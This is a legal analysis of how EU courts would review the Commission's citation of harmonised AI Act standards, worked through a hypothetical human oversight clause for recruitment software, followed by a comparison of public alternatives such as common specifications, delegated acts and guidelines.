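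A member state can object to a standard years after the two-month limit for an annulment action has passed. In August 2015 Germany objected to a standard for indoor sports floors that CEN had adopted in March 2006, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/145* (2017). The objection leads to a new Commission decision, which the member state can challenge within a new two-month period.

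Germany objected to six construction standards that year. The German Environment Ministry's *Construction products* explains that the government saw gaps in them that put building safety, public health and the environment at risk. Its objection to one of the six, on wood flooring, shows how little even a justified objection can achieve. Clause 4.4 left the assessment of certain dangerous substances to the rules of the country where the flooring was used. Germany asked the Commission to withdraw the standard's citation, or at least to exclude the clause so that member states could regulate the substances themselves.

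In *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/133* (2017), the European Commission agreed that the clause was unlawful, because a harmonised standard must contain the assessment methods itself. It excluded the clause but kept the citation for the rest of the standard. It also said that member states still could not fill the gap, because EU law on construction products was exhaustive, so Germany did not get the power it wanted after waiting 17 months for the decision.

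Germany challenged the flooring decision in the General Court on 19 April 2017 (T-229/17), according to the notice of the case, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Skarga wniesiona w dniu 19 kwietnia 2017 r* (2017). This was the last day the court's rules allowed. EUWID's *ECG confirms European harmonisation of standards* (2019) reports that the court dismissed the action on 10 April 2019 and did not accept additional national requirements for products that harmonised standards cover. The Hauptverband der Deutschen Bauindustrie, a construction industry association, complained in *Lücken in europäischen Bauproduktnormen bleiben ungeschlossen* (2019) that the court had missed a chance to let national rules temporarily close gaps in the standards. A second German action, over standards for storage tanks (T-53/18), failed in July 2019. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in both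 cases in December 2020.

Cuccuru disagrees with Dingemann and Kottmann, who wrote the German legal opinion, about whether a member state must object before it sues. Cuccuru thinks that it must, because the legislature created a special procedure for these disputes, and cites *Cremonini* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that judges could not restrict goods covered by a presumption of conformity. Dingemann and Kottmann hold that a state can sue immediately. Kottmann was one of Germany's lawyers in the flooring case, but they have the better argument. Article 263 gives member states a right to sue without requiring a prior objection, and *Cremonini* arose from a criminal trial in Italy, not from a government's action against the Commission. A cautious government would sue within the deadline and also lodge an objection.

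### Going through a national court

Companies and individuals who cannot sue directly in the EU courts can still get a question to the Court of Justice through a case in a national court. In 2014 Finland's safety agency, Tukes, ordered the Finnish company Anstar to stop using the CE marking on four categories of steel parts for concrete, including anchor bolts and balcony connections. Anstar had relied on a harmonised standard for steel structures, but Tukes argued that the standard did not cover the products because the Commission's mandate to CEN did not mention them. Anstar sued in Helsinki, and the court asked the Court of Justice what the standard covered.

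In *Anstar* (C-630/16, Eighth Chamber, 14 December 2017), the EU Court of Justice set out how to interpret a harmonised standard. Judges look first at its text and annexes, then read it in light of the Commission's mandate for it. They cannot give the standard a wider scope than the mandate, and standards bodies' guidelines on its scope do not bind them. The Court left the Finnish judges to decide which standard applied to each product.

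Under the ruling, a national court can refuse to read an AI standard as covering a subject that the Commission did not ask for. This would help little with human oversight, where the Commission's request covers all of Article 14 but is too vague.

A national judge can also ask the Court of Justice whether an EU act is valid. Since *Foto-Frost* (1987), national courts may not declare EU acts invalid themselves, so a judge with serious doubts must refer the question. In a case about a standard, it is safest to ask whether the citation is valid. The Court can interpret a harmonised standard under *James Elliott*, but Article 267 lets it rule on validity only for acts of the Union's institutions, bodies, offices or agencies.

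The French banking federation used this route to challenge guidelines that nobody could ask the EU courts to annul directly. In 2016 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor their retail products. France's banking supervisor announced that it would comply and expected banks to do the same. The federation asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the announcement, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers.

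In July 2021 the Grand Chamber ruled in *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19) that the European Banking Authority's guidelines had no binding legal effects, so no one could bring an annulment action against them. But the Court could still examine their validity when a national court asked. EU law did not require the French banking federation to show that the guidelines were of direct and individual concern to it before contesting their validity in a French court. The Court found that the agency had acted within its powers and that the guidelines were valid.

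The same reasoning should apply to the Commission's non-binding documents on standards, since they are acts of an EU institution. Dingemann and Kottmann note that such guidance generally cannot be challenged under Article 263 unless it creates new obligations, although it can commit the Commission to following its own policy. A claimant might therefore be unable to challenge the checklist for AI standards directly, but could question it in a national case whose outcome depended on it.

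In *TWD* (1994), the Court held that a company that could undoubtedly have challenged a decision in Luxembourg, but let the deadline pass, could not later contest it through a national court. This rule is a serious risk for a company that the Commission names in a decision, but less so for a provider affected by a citation, because the provider's right to sue in Luxembourg is doubtful.

### The plea of illegality and damages

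A claimant challenging a citation before the EU courts can also challenge the rules behind it. In the 1950s, the Meroni company sued over its own bill for the scrap levy, and the Court allowed it to argue that the general decisions behind the levy were unlawful, even though the deadline for challenging those decisions had passed. Under Article 277 TFEU, a party could similarly argue that Article 40 of the AI Act gives private bodies too much power. This is the most direct way to raise the delegation question, because the period for challenging the Act expired in 2024. The plea may not be available against the standardisation request, which is addressed to two associations and is arguably not an act of general application.

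Claimants are unlikely to win damages. Dingemann and Kottmann argue that the Union is not liable for errors in a standard, because private bodies wrote it, but could be liable for the Commission's decision to cite it. The claimant would have to show that the Commission had broken a rule meant to protect individuals, and that the breach was "sufficiently serious", meaning that the Commission had manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion. The claimant would also have to prove that the breach caused the loss, which is difficult when every manufacturer remains responsible for its own product. They add that the more the Commission is required to check a standard, the greater its liability. This gives it a financial reason to define its own review narrowly.

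A company that wins an annulment may still receive no compensation. Dyson had the Commission's energy label rules for vacuum cleaners annulled because of the test with empty dust containers, then sued for its losses. The EU General Court dismissed the claim in *Dyson Ltd v European Commission* (2021) because the Commission's breach was not serious enough.

### Three imagined claimants

Suppose the Commission publishes its citation of a human oversight standard on 1 September 2027. Under one clause, a company that uses recruitment software meets the oversight requirement if its staff check a random sample of rejected applications each month. The deadline for an annulment action would be 25 November. The Act's rules on recruitment software apply from 2 December, so the deadline would pass a week before the clause could affect anyone's job application under those rules.

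In March 2028 the software wrongly rejects a woman applying for a job as an accountant, and nobody checks her application. She is too late for an annulment action, and she could not have shown direct concern anyway. She can sue the employer, for example for discrimination. The employer may rely on the standard, but after *James Elliott* the judge can treat it as a rule on market access that does not decide a private claim. A judge who can decide the case without the standard has no reason to refer a question about it.

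Her better route is to complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Article 85 lets anyone complain about a suspected breach. If the authority refuses to act because the system follows a cited standard, and national law lets her challenge that refusal, the validity of the citation becomes important to her case. She can then ask the judge to refer that question to the EU courts. But the Act only requires authorities to take complaints into account, so some may close her file without a decision she can contest.

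A small AI company has a different grievance. Its software sends the least certain rejections to a human reviewer, which catches more errors than reviewing a random sample, but its customers want a product that follows the standard. The company has until 25 November to bring an annulment action, in which it can argue that the citation is a regulatory act of direct concern to it. It would have to pay for a case that the court might dismiss without examining the clause.

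If the company waits, it can still defend itself when an authority orders it to change the product. It can argue in a national court that its system meets Article 14 without the standard, and ask for a reference on the meaning of the clause, as Anstar did, or on the validity of the citation. But customers may leave long before any authority acts, and lost sales alone give the company no order to challenge in a national court.

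A member state has the most options. It can sue by 25 November without showing that it is affected. If problems appear only in 2029, it can lodge a formal objection then and challenge the Commission's decision. In either case it can argue that how much checking to require was a political choice that a private body had no right to make. The rejected applicant may therefore do best to persuade her government to act, or the European Parliament, which can also object and sue.

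The flooring case shows the risk to that government. If the Commission excluded the clause, providers would have to meet Article 14 without it, and the state probably could not impose its own rule on how many rejections a person must check. The Act does let states adopt laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, but it is unclear whether this covers job applicants.

### Whether people have effective protection

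Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a court. Cuccuru concludes that successful actions against citations are unlikely, whoever brings them. In *Regulating European Standardisation through Law*, Medzmariashvili (2019) argues that the law should at least hold standard-setting accountable, since people without a democratic mandate write rules on health, safety and the environment. She proposes using judicial review to make the process more open and inclusive.

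In 2002 Advocate General Francis Jacobs had already told the Court of Justice, in a case brought by a Spanish farmers' association, that a preliminary reference from a national court was not an adequate substitute for a direct action. The national judge decides whether to refer and how to phrase the question, and a person may have to break a rule to get before a judge. The rejected applicant cannot get to court even that way, because the oversight rules impose no duties on her.

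The Court rejected Jacobs's proposal to relax the test for standing. It replied that the Treaties provide a complete system of remedies, in which people who cannot sue in Luxembourg can go to national courts, and that member states must make sure these routes exist. The Lisbon Treaty later relaxed the rules on standing slightly with the regulatory act test. The French banking case supports the Court's reply, since a federation that could not have brought an annulment action still got a Grand Chamber ruling on whether an EU agency had exceeded its powers.

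The applicant would also have faced the same test for standing and the same two-month deadline if the Commission had written the sampling rule itself, as a common specification. Delegation is therefore not the main reason she has trouble reaching a court. This weakens the argument that the gaps breach the *Meroni* rule against delegation that reduces legal protection.

Delegation still makes one difference to a challenger, because the standard doesn't include reasons she could use against it. The Commission would have to give reasons for its own rule.

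The existing routes are slow but adequate for the member state, and probably for the company. The applicant's protection, however, depends on national law. If the same software wrongly rejects two people in different countries, one may be able to get a question about the citation before the Court of Justice, while the other may be left with only a complaint that has been closed.

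## How closely a court would look, and what its ruling would do

If a claimant gets past the rules on standing and deadlines, the judges would turn to the imagined clause on recruitment software, under which an employer has enough human oversight if its staff check a random sample of rejected applications each month. Suppose the software rejects 2,000 applicants a month, 100 of them wrongly, and staff check 100 rejections and recognise 60% of the mistakes they see. On average, they would correct three wrong rejections a month and leave 97 standing. They would spot at least one in about 19 months out of 20. The monthly check would therefore usually show staff that the software makes mistakes, but it would correct few of them.

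The EU courts examine some questions closely and leave others largely to the Commission, so they could reject one argument against the clause and accept another.

### Deference on technical questions

When a Commission decision involves a complex technical or economic assessment, the judges carry out what Kalintiri describes as "marginal review". They check whether the Commission followed the procedural rules, gave adequate reasons, got the facts right and avoided a manifest error or a misuse of its powers, but they do not redo the assessment. A claimant must show that the assessment is implausible, not just that a better one was possible.

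The Court was very deferential in *Fedesa* (C-331/88, 1990), where makers of animal medicines challenged an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. Scientific advisers had found no harm to consumers, and the Commission had proposed allowing some of the hormones. As Medzmariashvili recounts, the Court upheld the ban without examining the science, because public opinion was divided and the legislature did not have to rely on scientific data alone. The judges were deferring to a political choice made by a political institution, and JTC 21 has no claim to that kind of deference.

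*Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005) shows the limits of deference. In October 2001, the Commission blocked Tetra, which dominated the market for carton packaging, from buying Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. According to an account on Mondaq, a legal news site, the Commission expected Tetra to push its carton customers into buying Sidel's machines and rejected its promise not to offer the two products together. The General Court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in what Quack, Ehlermann and colleagues (2005), in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update*, call a landmark judgment. The Commission has a margin of discretion in economic matters, but judges must still check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant information, and can support the conclusion.

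The General Court applied the same formula to technical evidence in its 2007 *Microsoft* judgment. According to Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), the Court of Justice did not depart from it in 2023, when it set aside a judgment against the Commission in another merger case. In a 2008 merger judgment (C-413/06 P), the Court of Justice refused to set a higher standard of proof for prohibitions than for approvals. By analogy, the Commission needs evidence to cite a standard just as it does to reject one.

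For the sampling clause, the judges would want to see the tests or studies behind the Commission's view that a sample is enough. If the file contained a trial in which monthly samples led employers to repair faulty software within weeks, the clause would probably survive, even if the claimant's expert preferred another method. The judges would have little reason to defer to the Commission if the file contained nothing on how many wrong rejections reviewers catch.

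The Court of Justice defers to the Commission's assessments, but not to its interpretation of the law. In *British Aggregates* (C-487/06 P, 2008), it criticised the lower court for giving the Commission discretion over whether a national measure counted as state aid, which is a legal concept. It is also partly a legal question whether oversight can be "effective" under Article 14 if it leaves most wrong rejections uncorrected. If the Court held that it cannot, the clause would fail however good the statistics were.

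### Careful examination and adequate reasons

The judges can avoid a scientific dispute by asking how the Commission reached its decision, as they did in a case on titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The Commission had classified some powder forms of it as a suspected carcinogen, following an opinion from the risk assessment committee of the EU's chemicals agency. In 2022 the General Court found that the committee had not properly considered the density of the particles when it interpreted a decisive study. ALTIUS's *Titanium dioxide* explains that the Commission made the same manifest error by relying on the opinion.

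On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Court had gone beyond the limits of its review, but still upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant aspects into account. Bailleux sees in the ruling a reluctance to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. The ruling is most useful for standards because it shows that a court can annul a Commission decision over an expert body's omission. If JTC 21 never considered what happens to applicants outside the sample, and the Commission did not fill the gap, the citation would have the same weakness.

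The duty behind this approach comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991) (C-269/90). The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope, which was exempt from customs duty unless European industry made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The customs office first let it in free of duty, but in 1982 it demanded DM 31,110. The Commission decided in 1983 that a Philips model was equivalent, and the customs office then rejected the university's application for exemption. The German court that referred the case doubted whether a limited review was still acceptable. The Court of Justice kept the Commission's discretion but held that procedural guarantees matter even more where an institution has discretion, and it found three breaches:

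- The Commission admitted that it always followed its group of experts, because it had no other source of information. Nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the fields in which the university would use the microscope, including chemistry and biology, or had consulted anyone who did.
- The university had no opportunity to explain its research needs or comment on the experts' information.
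- The Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

The Court declared the decision invalid without deciding whether the Philips microscope was as good as the Japanese one.

A claimant could make the first and third points against a citation. The judges would ask who in the Commission had examined the sampling clause, whether they understood recruitment and discrimination as well as software, and where they had recorded their conclusions. The Commission is in a better position than in 1983, since it does not always follow JTC 21. It made the committee redraft the cybersecurity standard, and the Ombudsman found that the Commission's review had substance. But evidence of general supervision does not show that officials noticed this clause, and the Commission keeps no file of the committee's minutes.

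The second point probably would not help, because the microscope decision concerned one importer, and EU courts do not normally give individuals a right to be heard before an institution adopts a general rule. They also accept shorter reasons for general rules than for individual decisions. Even so, if the citation said only that the standard met the requirements, the lack of reasons would be one of the claimant's best arguments. A win might be temporary, though, because the Commission could examine the clause again, explain why a sample was enough and cite the same text.

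### Strict review where fundamental rights are at stake

EU measures must be proportionate, meaning suitable for their aim and no more restrictive than necessary. How strictly judges apply this test depends on the rights involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Rights Ireland* ruling (C-293/12, 2014) concerned a directive challenged by an Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 Austrian applicants. The directive made telephone and internet companies keep data on everyone's communications, though not their content, so that authorities could use it against serious crime.

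The Court accepted that the data could help fight serious crime, but held that this aim did not by itself make the measure necessary. Because the interference with private life was wide-ranging and particularly serious, the legislature had less discretion and the judges would review the measure strictly. Such a law must contain clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards against abuse, especially when machines process the data. The Court declared the directive invalid. It covered almost the entire European population, including people with no link to crime. It also set no objective criterion for access to the data and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first.

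A case on air passengers deals more directly with human oversight. Under an EU directive, a special unit in each member state compares passenger records with databases and preset criteria to look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) (C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading. A person must review every match individually, because the system wrongly flags a substantial number of passengers. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this review aims to identify as many false matches as possible. The reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and the unit must keep records. Authorities may not base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated result alone. Passengers must also be able to understand the system well enough to decide whether to go to court.

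A clause that let this unit check only a random sample of matches would clearly fail. The recruitment case is harder to decide. The passenger directive already required a review of every match, so the Court did not create a general right to have a person check every automated decision. A rejected applicant loses a chance of a job, whereas a flagged passenger may face the police. The employer is also a private party, and the clause permits weak oversight but does not require anyone to reject applicants. The judges would probably review the citation less strictly than the data directive, but more strictly than a test method for cables.

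The judges would want evidence on who the 97 uncorrected applicants are. If most are women or disabled people, the right to non-discrimination is at stake and the Commission needs a strong justification. The judges would also ask whether another method would protect applicants better at no greater cost. Suppose the 100 rejections about which the software is least certain include 40 of the 100 mistakes. Staff who checked those rejections would correct 24 mistakes a month, compared with three if they checked a random sample of the same size. The Commission would have to explain why a random sample was enough, perhaps because it also finds mistakes in rejections about which the software is confident.

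Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect people, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The Commission could argue that this already protects applicants, so the standard need not provide all the protection itself. The claimant could answer that the clause misleads employers, who might follow it and still break data protection law. The clause would probably survive if the standard also gave each rejected applicant an individual review on request. Without such a safeguard, it would be at serious risk of being struck down.

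### Whether a private body could make the choice

Good statistics and a carefully prepared file could help the Commission with the first three kinds of review, but they would not answer the objection that CEN and CENELEC had no right to decide how much checking is enough. On that objection, the judges would look for who made the choice. They would read Article 14, which requires oversight "commensurate" with the risk, and then the standardisation request, which gives no criterion for how many decisions a person must check. If neither settled the matter, they would examine the Commission's assessment to see whether it had judged the matter for itself or simply accepted JTC 21's choice.

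The judges would owe the Commission little deference, because the limits of an institution's powers are a question of law. They can also raise a lack of competence on their own initiative, even if the claimant has argued only that the clause is unreasonable. Palumbo cites a 2025 General Court judgment, *Madre Querida* (T-781/22), among the rulings that reserve the balancing of interests on controversial questions to the legislature.

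The Commission's best defence is that Article 14 requires providers to identify suitable oversight measures, and the standard only describes one of them. That defence works for a clause that requires each provider to choose a sample size and justify it. It is weaker for a clause under which a sample is always enough, because the committee has then decided that most wrong rejections will go unchecked. Such a clause should fail under existing case law, though this is uncertain because no EU court has yet annulled the citation of a standard on this ground.

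### Reviewing the process instead of the content

Judges know little about engineering, and Schepel once asked whether the Court knew what a kilonewton was. The Court can appoint experts, and CEN and CENELEC have proposed, in a paper that Medzmariashvili quotes, that their technical committees supply technical interpretations when the Commission is in court over a standard. Those interpretations would help explain a unit of measurement, but if the dispute were about a political choice, the Commission would be asking the committee that made the choice to explain it.

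Medzmariashvili argues that courts should review how a standard was made but not the technical solution it adopts. She takes her criteria from Regulation 1025/2012, including openness, transparency and independence from special interests. Judges would ask whether affected groups could take part, whether the process was free from bias, and whether the drafters used the best expertise available. Standards bodies that expected these questions would improve their procedures before anyone sued. Rob van Gestel and Hans Micklitz had already argued in 2013 that judicial review was breaking down the "club house" of private standardisation bodies, and in 2018 Carlo Tovo connected the review of harmonised standards to the legitimacy of private rule-making.

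Medzmariashvili's model is *Pfizer* (T-13/99, 2002), in which a manufacturer challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The General Court required scientific advice to meet standards of excellence, transparency and independence, then upheld the ban. Drawing on other scholars, she regrets that the judges did not fully apply these standards to the evidence before them, which included only one case of possible transfer of resistance and a Danish experiment. Courts can therefore announce demanding procedural rules and still accept weak evidence. She also admits that the line between process and content is extremely thin, because a judge who compares a standard with the Act's requirements has already begun to examine its content.

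JTC 21 would have trouble passing such a review. The committee does not publish its members' affiliations or its minutes. If a small group finished the sampling clause on the fast track, and the standards bodies deferred every enquiry comment to the next edition, a claimant could show that objections had no chance of changing the text. A court reviewing only the process might strike down the clause for that reason.

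If JTC 21 corrected all this, giving trade unions and job applicants' groups half the seats, publishing every document, answering every comment and adopting the same clause by a large majority, the clause would pass a purely procedural review. The committee would still have decided how many people may wrongly lose the chance of a job so that employers can save on staff, and voters could not remove its members. In *Pfizer*, the General Court said that scientific experts have "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility". That is a reason to leave the final decision to public institutions, however well the experts work. Hofmann similarly calls standardisation political partly because someone must assess which risks are acceptable to society, and according to which norms.

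Process review is still valuable because a court that insists on reasons and minutes is more likely to discover that a committee made a political choice. It is also the right approach for technical clauses, where a fair and expert process is good evidence of a sound result. But once judges find a political choice, they have to ask whether the committee was entitled to make it.

### What a ruling would change

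A claimant who wins may get much less than the removal of the clause. The table sets out the main outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Position of a provider that relied on the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | The judges interpret the clause to fit the Act and fundamental rights, for example by allowing samples only if applicants can also ask for a review | Has the presumption of conformity only if its system fits the narrower reading |
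| Restricted citation | The judges annul the citation for this clause alone, or the Commission excludes the clause | Keeps the presumption for the rest of the standard, but must justify its level of checking |
| Annulment | In a direct action, the judges remove the whole citation | Loses the presumption, normally from the date of citation |
| Invalidity | On a reference from a national court, the Court of Justice declares the citation invalid | In practice the same as annulment, since other national courts can rely on the ruling |
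| Effects kept for a time | The judges annul the citation or declare it invalid, but leave it in force until a set date or a replacement | Keeps the presumption during that period |

A narrow reading is the mildest result for the system as a whole, and the passenger data case shows how much the Court can add to a rule through interpretation. But the Court's interpretations normally apply from the date a rule took effect, so an employer might learn in 2030 that the monthly samples it had relied on since 2027 had never been enough. Interpretation also has limits, because judges cannot read "a random sample" as "every application".

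The judges can remove a single clause only if the rest of the citation makes sense without it. They could probably remove the sampling clause, since the standard's rules on override buttons and training do not depend on it. But a defect in the procedure for the whole standard could invalidate the whole citation.

If a court strikes down the citation, the European standard itself survives. Medzmariashvili points out that companies could keep using the text, but it would no longer give them a presumption of conformity. Their software would not automatically become illegal, but they would have to show an authority, with their own tests and documents, that their oversight meets Article 14. A company that had followed a cited standard in good faith would have a strong argument against a fine, because the Act requires authorities to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent. Providers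 of biometric systems would be worse off than the recruitment company. If the citation had allowed them to assess their own products, they might now need a notified body to do it.

The titanium dioxide ruling freed manufacturers from a burden, whereas losing a citation would take away an advantage that providers had paid to obtain. The ruling took effect immediately, and eco-institut (2025), a German testing laboratory, told readers that the earlier labelling requirements no longer applied.

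Article 264 TFEU lets the Court decide which effects of an annulled act remain in force, and the Court does the same when it declares an act invalid on a reference from a national court. It used this power in the sea patrol case. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Advocate General proposed suspending the effects of the ruling to give the legislature time, but the Court set no such limit, so the directive was invalid from the day it had entered into force, eight years earlier. In December 2014, the European Parliament's Legal Service was still working out the consequences in *Questions relating to the judgment of the Court of Justice* (2014).

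The Court's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment (C-311/18) suggests that companies may not get a transition period. The Court struck down the Commission's decision on Privacy Shield, a scheme for sending personal data to the United States, and refused to keep it in force because other data protection rules would prevent a legal vacuum. Striking down a citation would not create a vacuum either, since Article 14 would still apply and companies could prove compliance without the standard. To get a transition period, providers would have to argue that thousands of them could not do so at once. The judges would have to weigh that against the interests of applicants whom employers would keep rejecting without a check.

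### Why a court might hesitate

The effect of a ruling would depend on its grounds. If the judges annulled the citation because the Commission gave poor reasons, the ruling would affect only that standard. If they held that private bodies may not decide how much risk is acceptable, manufacturers and campaigners could use the same argument against standards for toys, lifts and medical devices, many of which also set levels of acceptable risk. After *James Elliott*, industry and standards bodies already feared that the Court had opened a "Pandora's box" and that any manufacturer might challenge any standard.

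The effects could reach beyond products to company accounts. A privately funded board writes international accounting standards, and Hofmann describes how the EU has made them binding by referring to them in its own regulations. A sweeping ruling against private rule-makers would raise questions about these standards, even though the Commission adopts them through regulations rather than by citing a title in the Official Journal.

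Past cases also suggest caution. In *Cremonini* (1980), a case about electrical equipment, the Court applied a directive that relied on technical standards without questioning whether the arrangement was lawful. Medzmariashvili reads this as indirect support for the system, although nobody had asked the Court about delegation.

These concerns give the judges good reason to choose the narrowest ground that decides the case, but they don't justify upholding the sampling clause. The judges could annul the clause's citation because the Act protects fundamental rights, the request gave no criterion, and the clause itself fixed the level of protection. Few product standards would share all three features. In *ABLV*, the Court limited an earlier delegation ruling in much the same way.

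## Returning the political choices to public bodies

If a court annuls the citation of the sampling clause for recruitment software, or the Commission refuses to cite it, employers will still need to know how many rejections a person must check. If nobody tells them, each software provider will pick its own level of checking and each national authority will judge it separately, so the same product could pass in Vienna and fail in Madrid. The table compares the ways a public body could settle the question.

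| Route | Who decides | Legal effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the AI Act | Parliament and the Council | Binds every provider | Proportionality and fundamental rights |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Binds every provider | Needs a power in the Act, for non-essential elements only |
| Common specification | The Commission, after a vote by member states | Presumption of conformity | Available only if standards are missing or inadequate |
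| Guidelines | The Commission alone | Does not bind companies | Cannot add obligations |
| Public limit with a private test method | A public body sets the limit, and CEN and CENELEC write the test | The limit takes the effect of the act that contains it | The test can change what the limit means |

### A level written into the Act

Parliament and the Council have the most discretion, because the Treaties give these political choices to them. They must still respect proportionality, so they could not require every employer to recheck every rejection if a lighter rule protected applicants equally well. They have already set the level of human checking once, by requiring two people to check biometric matches.

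The usual objection is that legislation is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law more than three years later. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months, from 19 November 2025 to 8 July 2026, but it mostly moved dates that both legislators wanted to move. Minimum levels of review for recruitment, credit and social benefits would be much harder to agree on.

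Following the approach in Article 51 would make amendments less frequent. The article presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that bring extra safety duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Parliament and the Council chose the measure and the initial threshold, and let the Commission, which answers to them, change the threshold as the technology develops. They could treat human oversight the same way, with an annex that sets a minimum level for each high-risk use.

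### Delegated acts

A law that lets the Commission adopt delegated acts under Article 290 TFEU must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can adopt such acts to add uses to the high-risk list or update the documents a provider must keep. None of its delegated powers lets it add a required level to the articles on accuracy or human oversight, so the legislature would have to create a new power first.

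Parliament has more control over delegated acts than over common specifications. The Commission must notify Parliament of each delegated act, and either Parliament or the Council can then block it within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

The Act would still have to contain the essential elements. For recruitment software, whether a rejected applicant has a right to human review is probably essential, because it determines what protection the applicant has. The share of mistakes that reviewers must catch is easier to treat as detail, provided the Act states the aim and the factors to weigh.

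### Common specifications under Article 41

Article 41 already allows the Commission to write technical rules by implementing act, both for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have happened:

- No standards body accepted the request.
- The standards bodies missed the deadline.
- The standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns.
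- The standards do not comply with the request.

Another condition is that the Commission has not cited a standard covering the same requirement and does not expect to within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines satisfy the second ground for most subjects, but the Commission can hardly say that it expects no standard on human oversight while JTC 21 is finishing one.

The Commission could, however, rely on the third ground if it rejected the sampling clause for leaving too many applicants unprotected. If it cited the standard without that clause, the natural reading is that no cited standard covers the excluded part, although no court has ruled on this.

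The procedure has three steps. The Commission tells the member states' standards committee that it considers the conditions met. It then consults the Act's advisory forum, which brings together companies, civil society and academics and has CEN and CENELEC as permanent members. Finally, representatives of the member states vote on the draft. A qualified majority against the draft blocks it unless an appeal committee decides otherwise. Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but cannot block the act.

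A common specification is more binding than a standard. Both give a presumption of conformity, but a provider that does not follow a common specification must justify that its own solution is "at least equivalent". If the specification required reviewers to correct half of all wrong rejections, any alternative would have to correct at least as many.

The Commission must repeal a common specification when it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement. A political choice could therefore go back to JTC 21 a few years later. To prevent that, the Commission would have to keep the level out of any later citation.

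*Meroni* is no obstacle here, because the Commission is one of the Union's own institutions. Article 291 TFEU, on implementing acts, sets the limits. In its 2014 EURES judgment (C-65/13), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail that serves a law's general aims and is necessary or appropriate for applying it, but may not supplement or amend the law, even on non-essential points. The dispute would be about whether a requirement to "correct half of all wrong rejections" explains what effective oversight means or adds a new duty.

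Medical tests offer a precedent for the first view. In Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107, which contains common specifications for the riskiest laboratory tests, the Commission requires first-line HIV antibody tests to give a correct negative result for at least 99.5% of blood donors without the virus, measured on at least 5,000 of them. The tests may therefore wrongly flag at most 0.5% of these donors, which is the same kind of limit as a cap on honest benefit claimants wrongly flagged, and the Commission set it by implementing act. The third ground in Article 41 also suggests that Parliament and the Council expected the Commission to deal with fundamental rights when standards failed to.

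The HIV limit is less controversial, though, because a second test follows a positive result and hardly anyone disputes the priorities. The Commission must also leave political choices of the kind at issue in *Parliament v Council* to the legislature. A common specification for recruitment software would probably meet that requirement, since Article 14 states the aim and the factors, and applicants keep their rights under data protection law. A specification that allowed software to stop someone's benefits without prior review would be much more likely to breach it.

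### Guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act, including the requirements for high-risk systems. Guidelines are the quickest route because they need no vote by member states. They could use worked examples to explain that a monthly sample that corrects three of 100 wrong rejections is not effective oversight.

Guidelines give no presumption of conformity and cannot impose a duty that is not in the Act, so a provider could ignore a numerical limit in them and justify a different one. If national authorities treated that limit as binding, the Commission would have made a rule without the votes that a common specification or a delegated act requires. Guidelines suit examples, lists of relevant factors, and clear cases of compliance and non-compliance, but are a poor place for a numerical limit.

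### A public limit and a private test method

Under the watercraft noise rules and the tobacco limits, the legislature sets the maximum and a standards body explains how to measure it. The AI Act could divide the work the same way. In the recruitment example, a public body would require reviewers to correct at least half of all wrong rejections, and JTC 21 would write the test.

Reviewers in that example recognise 60% of the mistakes they see, so they must see about 84 of the 100 wrong rejections each month to correct 50. If they choose cases at random, they have to check about 1,670 of the 2,000 rejections. If the 1,000 rejections with the lowest confidence scores contain 90 of the mistakes, checking only those would correct 54. The employer could choose the cheaper method, and applicants would still get the protection the public body decided on.

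JTC 21 would still have to leave some choices to the public body. Suppose a test plants 100 wrong rejections among real ones and reviewers correct 54. The true correction rate is then probably between 44% and 63%, so the employer may or may not meet the limit of half. Passing the employer unless the test clearly shows a failure favours employers, while requiring a clear pass favours applicants. The public body should choose between these rules when it sets the limit. It should also specify what the planted cases must look like, because mistakes that are easy to spot would make any reviewer seem effective.

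This division would fit the existing Act fairly well. Article 15 already requires the Commission to work with metrology bodies to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. But nobody has yet set the limits, and until someone does, the standard can cover the method and Annex ZA can leave out the limits.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act treats the large models behind chatbots differently. Article 56 tells the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the first code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation. The experts began in autumn 2024, published three drafts, and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

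On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, both found the code adequate. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it gives no presumption of conformity. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

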